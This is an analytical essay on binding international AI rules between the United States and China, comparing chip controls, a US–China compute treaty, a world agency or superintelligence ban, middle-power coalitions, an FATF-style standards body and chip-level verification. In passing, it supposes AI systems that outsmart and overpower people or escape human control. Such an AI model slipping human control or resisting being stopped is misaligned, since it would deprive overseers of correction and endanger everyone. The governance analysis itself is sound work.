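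The American armed forces face the same temptation. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. In June Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement, but Congress has not passed them. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports both the announcement and the bills. Such a law would bind the Pentagon more than an unwritten understanding between two presidents, but it would reassure China only if China could see that commanders obeyed it.

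Trump described the results broadly, saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". These remarks are compatible with his rejection of "globalist regulation" if he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies and would accept light ones agreed directly with Xi. They also suggest he is unlikely to accept a limit that would slow American companies.

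American domestic rules don't give Trump much to offer China either. On 29 September he and six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. If the United States promised China that its developers would test every advanced model before release, it would be relying on those companies to keep a promise they could legally break.

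Beijing has not offered to slow down either. When prominent Americans called in September for limits on the pace of AI development, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering" meant to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Trump called the same fears a "sick conspiracy" that would help China. Each government interpreted a proposal for mutual restraint as a trick by the other side, as one would expect if both weigh relative gains heavily. Their tone has since softened, but neither has proposed a cap.

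*中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN, 2026) reported from Taiwan that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced any result from it. Trump and Xi were preparing to meet that month for a fourth time.

### Does a hotline lead to a treaty or take its place?

Supporters of a gradual approach think rivals have to learn to talk before they can agree on rules. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, present the incident line as part of a "habit of talking" that the two governments need before an emergency. Cold War history seems to support this view. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban that August. In 1971 they agreed on ways to prevent accidental nuclear war, and in 1972 they agreed on limits to long-range missiles.

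The hotline came before the treaty but did not necessarily cause it. The two governments had been negotiating on nuclear tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave them a reason to want both agreements. The history does suggest that a hotline need not hinder a treaty when leaders already want one.

The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Their armed forces have had an agreement on maritime safety since 1998, and officials met under it in Shanghai as recently as 18–20 November, but it has not led to a treaty limiting either side's weapons. Having a channel also does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

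A hotline might also take the place of a treaty by making it easier to go without one. Fearon's bargaining model supports this, although applying it to AI is an inference. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent discount rate, agreement took one year on average. If a hotline prevented enough accidents to halve the yearly loss from having no agreement, each side could hold out longer for the terms it wanted. The average delay would double to two years, and the chance of agreement in the first year would fall from 63 per cent to 39 per cent. Leaders could also point to the hotline when voters asked what they had done.

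That would still be a reasonable trade if the hotline prevented a war. The model also leaves out what the two sides might learn about each other from using the channel. A government that promptly reported its own accidents, even when this was embarrassing, would give its rival some reason to trust it on other matters, whereas using the channel to deny responsibility would make the rival trust it less.

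Kratsios's warning against a drift towards global governance suggests that at least part of the Trump administration wants the talks to go no further than dialogue. Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that they should go further and turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from sharing information to setting a standard, and the two governments could begin with tests that both already run.

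Progress on conventional military risks gives some idea of how fast such a step might come. After the September summit, Beijing disclosed that the two armed forces were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents. It concerns familiar dangers, such as ships and aircraft coming too close, and officials can draw on decades of earlier talks, but it was still unfinished in early December. The Korea Times attributes the slow pace to disagreements within the American administration.

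## Which designs for binding AI rules fit the present distribution of power?

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not produced a written rule on AI, so people outside both governments have drafted their own. Their designs fall into five groups. Most of the theories in the table are inferences, because the designers seldom name one.

| Design | Who writes the rule | How others see compliance | What happens to a violator | Theory it relies on | Where it could break |
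|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | The United States and allies that make chips or chipmaking machines | Export licences, location checks on chips | It loses its supply | Hegemonic stability, in Gilpin's coercive form | It leaves American developers free, and China makes its own chips |
| US–China agreement, later extended | The two governments | Inspectors and monitored data centres | Sanctions or worse for third countries; collapse of the deal if either power cheats | Snidal's small group of providers | One side expects to fall behind |
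| Universal treaty or agency | All states | International inspectors | Referral to the UN Security Council | Liberal institutionalism | The United States or China stays out, or vetoes a penalty |
| Coalition of other states | Middle powers | Tests and audits before sale | The company loses their customers | Liberal institutionalism, with some of Gilpin's market leverage | American retaliation; systems that nobody sells |
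| Standards body without inspectors | Member governments | Reviews of each country's laws and regulators | Members restrict AI trade with it | Keohane on information and reputation | Nobody dares to fail the United States or China |

### A rule that comes with the chips

The United States could use its export controls to enforce safety rules without a treaty, by allowing sales of advanced chips only to countries whose developers test their models and report incidents. Most countries have no comparable supplier, so Gilpin would expect them to accept these terms.

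Washington would also need to know where the chips went. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. A trusted server could check this by sending the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable.

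This design fits the distribution of chips much better than the distribution of models. Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, argues that chip controls restrict work at the frontier but do little to contain less advanced AI, because open models spread and become cheaper to run. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, expects developing countries to ignore American warnings if Chinese firms offer them cheaper AI and the United States offers no alternative. The rule would also let Washington decide how much to restrict the most capable developers, which are American.

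### Washington and Beijing first

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed draft of a US–China agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Their agreement would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

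The United States and China would form an executive council and could add other powerful states later. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover systems on the scale of those released in early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

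To enforce this, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass the lower threshold in a week but take about two years to reach the upper one.

Limits on computing power become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years, and nobody would need permission to train it. They therefore also want to ban some AI research and verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that this is controversial. Verifying a research ban would also be far harder for inspectors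 than counting chips.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and perhaps action to disrupt their projects. This resembles the cartel that Coe and Vaynman found behind the nuclear non-proliferation regime, and the distribution of chips and models makes such a cartel feasible. The difficulty is persuading the founders to form it. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan gives up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't exist, so they propose to start with transparency and add restrictions in stages.

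The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was complying, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. Better verification could resolve the doubt about Washington but not the one about Beijing, whose objection is to relative gains.

In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two governments exchange testing methods and keep export controls and binding commitments out of the talks. They think this could grow into a wider network for reducing risks, but they don't want it to become global regulation. Their plan is the easiest to start, but it might never lead to binding rules.

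Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare non-proliferation, a verification regime, and an international monopoly in which one joint body would develop the technology. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty, which was also the difficulty with the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for atomic energy. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible.

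### A world agency or a ban on superintelligence

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, proposed that a body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, should oversee superintelligence and have the power to inspect and audit the largest projects. António Guterres soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single institution had faded because AI involved too many kinds of problem and actor for one body, and relations between the great powers were too difficult.

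An "IAEA for AI" would also inherit the IAEA's weaknesses, including its dependence on a Security Council where the United States and China have vetoes. Trager, Harack and colleagues note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that less advanced states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. American and Chinese developers would worry about foreign inspectors for the same reason.

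Others want a treaty that bans superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group Control AI, argues for a worldwide ban on systems that can outsmart and overpower people. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public supports it. The AI Futures Project, a research group, instead wants to postpone superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

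Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* argues that states could agree because none of them gains from losing control of its own military systems. This is the kind of common interest that Keohane's theory requires. But a government may believe that it can keep control while its rival cannot, or that losing the race is the greater danger.

A ban also needs a test that inspectors can apply before the forbidden system exists. "Able to outsmart humans" is not such a test, so a treaty would have to use a proxy such as training compute. It would then need most of the mechanisms in Scher and colleagues' draft.

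A universal treaty can enter into force without the states that matter most to it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. An AI ban without the leading AI states might stigmatise the technology, but it would bind mostly countries that were not building it. If the United States and China wanted a ban, they could agree on it faster between themselves and invite other states afterwards. Singapore's suggested framework convention would impose lighter obligations on them at the start, so they would be less likely to boycott it.

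### A coalition that sells access to its markets

In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members act together without waiting for the two superpowers. To sell in any of these markets, companies would have to pass tests before release and accept independent audits. These countries would share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and would agree on "red lines" before the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

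Acting together matters because each company weighs the cost of complying with a rule against the sales it would lose by leaving. Suppose compliance costs a developer 20 a year. If only the EU adopts the rule and sales there bring in 15, the developer leaves Europe. If the whole coalition adopts it and sales there bring in 40, the developer complies. But if Washington threatens measures that would cost the developer another 30 for accepting foreign rules, compliance costs 50 and the developer leaves. The economies outside the United States and China produced about 57 per cent of world output in 2024, so the coalition could be a very large market, but it is much less certain that it would stay together under American tariffs.

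Like the EU's AI Act, the coalition's rules would probably miss models that a company uses only for its own research, and would do little to control open models that people had already downloaded. The design suits rules on commercial products but is a poor way to limit training.

### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, set out the fifth design in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. Trager (2026) sees little hope at present of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes a new organisation that would set safety standards and judge whether governments enforce them, without sending inspectors into companies.

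Governments would found the body with a declaration at a summit or a ministers' meeting, which he thinks could take only months. Its members would then agree on standards and write them into national law. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten vital infrastructure, and require companies to accept monitoring and outside safety tests. Recursive self-improvement could go ahead only under strict supervision, and people would have to be able to stop it.

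Laws are public, so the body could check without on-site inspections whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. Cloud providers would supply data on how developers use their computing power, and leading developers would agree to share some information directly. The body would certify the countries that met its standards and name those that didn't.

The penalty is loss of trade. Members could refuse AI products whose supply chain runs through a poorly regulated country, and refuse to sell that country chips, cloud services or the best models. Trager's examples are Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. He expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do.

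Trager and colleagues worked out much of this in 2023, calling the body an International AI Organization and modelling it partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how each state supervises its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from American airports if that supervision falls short.

The proposal also addressed states' usual reluctance to act together to punish. A country would keep its own certificate only if its laws restricted trade with uncertified countries. Penalties would therefore apply by default, and states would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

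On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the international standards could be precise, and the members would delegate the judging of countries to the body. The standards would create little or no legal obligation between states, since a summit declaration is not a treaty. The binding rules would be national laws, which a government could repeal if it accepted the loss of trade.

The design would also miss secret military projects. Trager and colleagues limited their version to civilian AI because they expected arms control to be slower. Two of the 12 authors worked at Microsoft. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the group itself warns that industry may capture a standards body, and a few companies hold much of the expertise.

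### Did the Financial Action Task Force depend on the dollar?

Trager's main evidence that such a body can work is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. An article in Fortune (2026) also argues that it is a better model than the nuclear one, because private firms develop AI on commercial infrastructure, while governments ran nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable sites. The G7 created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

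Experts from other countries grade each jurisdiction's laws against 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and grade how well its system works in practice on 11 outcomes, from "high" to "low". The second set of grades exists because a country can pass a good law and ignore it. Trager's reliance on public laws would have the same weakness. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a "low" grade on six of the 11 outcomes was enough to start a special review. A country that then fails to improve may go on a "grey list" of places under closer monitoring. The worst cases go on a "black list", and members must require their banks to treat business with those countries as high-risk.

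Banks do most of the punishing, by withdrawing from listed countries. Suppose a bank earns $3 million a year from customers in a listed country and spends $1 million on extra checks, leaving $2 million. If there is one chance in 500 that it misses a crime and loses $2 billion in fines and business, the expected loss is $4 million, so it leaves. If the worst penalty were $200 million, the expected loss would be $0.4 million and the bank would stay. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

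Very large penalties of this kind have come mainly from the United States. Banks settle most dollar payments through accounts at American banks, a process known as dollar clearing. Since the Patriot Act of October 2001, the US Treasury has been able to close those accounts to any foreign bank it considers a laundering risk. Trager himself mentions the fear of losing the relationships needed to clear dollars. If that fear alone explains compliance with the FATF's standards, the FATF is a committee through which the United States exercises its hegemony.

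The timing suggests that American pressure wasn't the only reason small financial centres reformed. The FATF published its first list of 15 uncooperative places in June 2000. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama had reformed enough to leave it by June 2001, before the Patriot Act. This isn't a clean test, because the Treasury had already told American banks to be careful with the listed places. But European and Japanese regulators also belonged to the FATF, and losing access to any of their markets would have seriously hurt a small financial centre.

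The record with powerful states is less encouraging for AI. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but never listed it. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, yet its members have not agreed to put Russia on either list.

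The FATF therefore seems to have needed a group of states that controlled something nearly everyone wanted. The dollar made exclusion much more expensive, though other financial centres added to the cost. American allies and Taiwan control most of the chip supply chain, which is a comparable bottleneck for AI. They could hurt almost any country by withholding their products, but they are unlikely to do this to the United States, which protects several of them and already applies its export law to many of those products. China has already lost access to the best chips and machines, so a threat to withhold them has little force. Certification might appeal more to Beijing if it restored some of that access, but Washington would have to agree.

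### What could the chips themselves prove?

Every design that limits training has to let rivals check one another without giving away secrets. In three 2025 papers on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Onni Aarne, James Petrie and others propose building the check into the chip. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone opens it. It would monitor the data going in and out, count the operations, and compare the count with a rule in its software. It could then sign a statement that a run stayed below, for example, 10²⁴ operations, without revealing the model or its training data. It could also stop the run at the limit. The design would be public, so both sides could examine it.

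A chip that reports one number and hides the rest could make a breach easier to detect without requiring more openness, much as a factory sensor did for the 1987 missile treaty. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

A simpler version would remove the ability to train. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley explain a plan they published with more than 20 other researchers in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models well but are impractical for training new ones. Monitors would then have less need to know what a data centre was doing.

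Neither plan deals with chips that already exist. If Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling into China is right, one per cent of the smuggled computing power could exceed Scher and colleagues' upper threshold in under two days. Scher and colleagues think that present technology can't verify how chips are used unless inspectors know where the chips are and can reach them, because an owner could decline to update the software.

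The chip's origin also matters. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. A government that suspects such features will want to inspect the factory as well as the chip's design.

Even if chips could verify compliance perfectly, governments would still have to decide what the limit should be, who may change it, and what to do when a country leaves the agreement. Proof of compliance also wouldn't persuade China to accept a cap that preserved the American lead.

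### Should states seek binding rules now?

Some people would rather start with domestic rules. Tech Policy Press reports that the heads of leading American AI companies published plans in June and July 2026 that involve no treaty. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants outside testing of every model above a compute threshold, and a regulator that can block releases and impose fines. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that credible testing and incident reporting would give American firms a competitive advantage, so the United States has reason to act alone.

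Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the usual conclusion that China would catch up. It estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it could not follow American work closely. If American companies held each model back for six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might barely change.

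This is a good argument for American regulation, and it removes an excuse for waiting for Beijing. But American regulation doesn't replace an international rule, because Chinese developers would continue at their own pace and the next American government could repeal the law. The company heads don't treat domestic rules as sufficient either. In September, Amodei called for slower progress across the field in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and Trager reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive have both asked for treaties on AI safety. Domestic law and international standards also help each other, since the international body Trager proposes would have nothing to certify in a country without a regulator.

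Another objection is that rules entrench whoever writes them. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that a country that sets standards can strengthen its technological lead and its companies' position abroad. They conclude that Washington should take part so that Beijing doesn't write the rules. Other countries could accept this premise and distrust both governments. A cap on training would be worse still for them, because it could preserve today's ranking for decades.

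A related fear is that the monitoring of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence soon. Others would be accepting new surveillance to guard against a risk they consider distant, and would want limits on how long the surveillance lasts.

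Poorer countries have a particular grievance because they often accept rules that others wrote. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* notes that countries entering the Global Partnership on AI must endorse the OECD's principles even if they had no say in them. The FATF has the same defect on a larger scale, since its 40 members set standards for about 200 jurisdictions. When its lists lead banks to withdraw, families who depend on money from relatives abroad may suffer.

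Former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) that a framework would be legitimate only if developing economies had a voice in it. Trager and colleagues would give them seats on the board and offer to monitor companies for governments that can't afford to. These are sensible concessions, though powerful states may demand extra votes in return for joining.

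Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, questions whether countries need a uniform rule. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that very different institutions were converging on similar aims. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, for example, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turobov would let governments recognise such rules as equivalent. That could work for AI in hiring or public services, where a weak rule mostly harms the country that adopts it. Mutual recognition is much riskier for the most capable systems, because one country's lax rule could endanger all the others.

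Poorer countries can also turn to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Perfil reports now has 38 countries. A Western standards body that offered them only audits and the threat of a blacklist would probably lose many of them to the Chinese organization.
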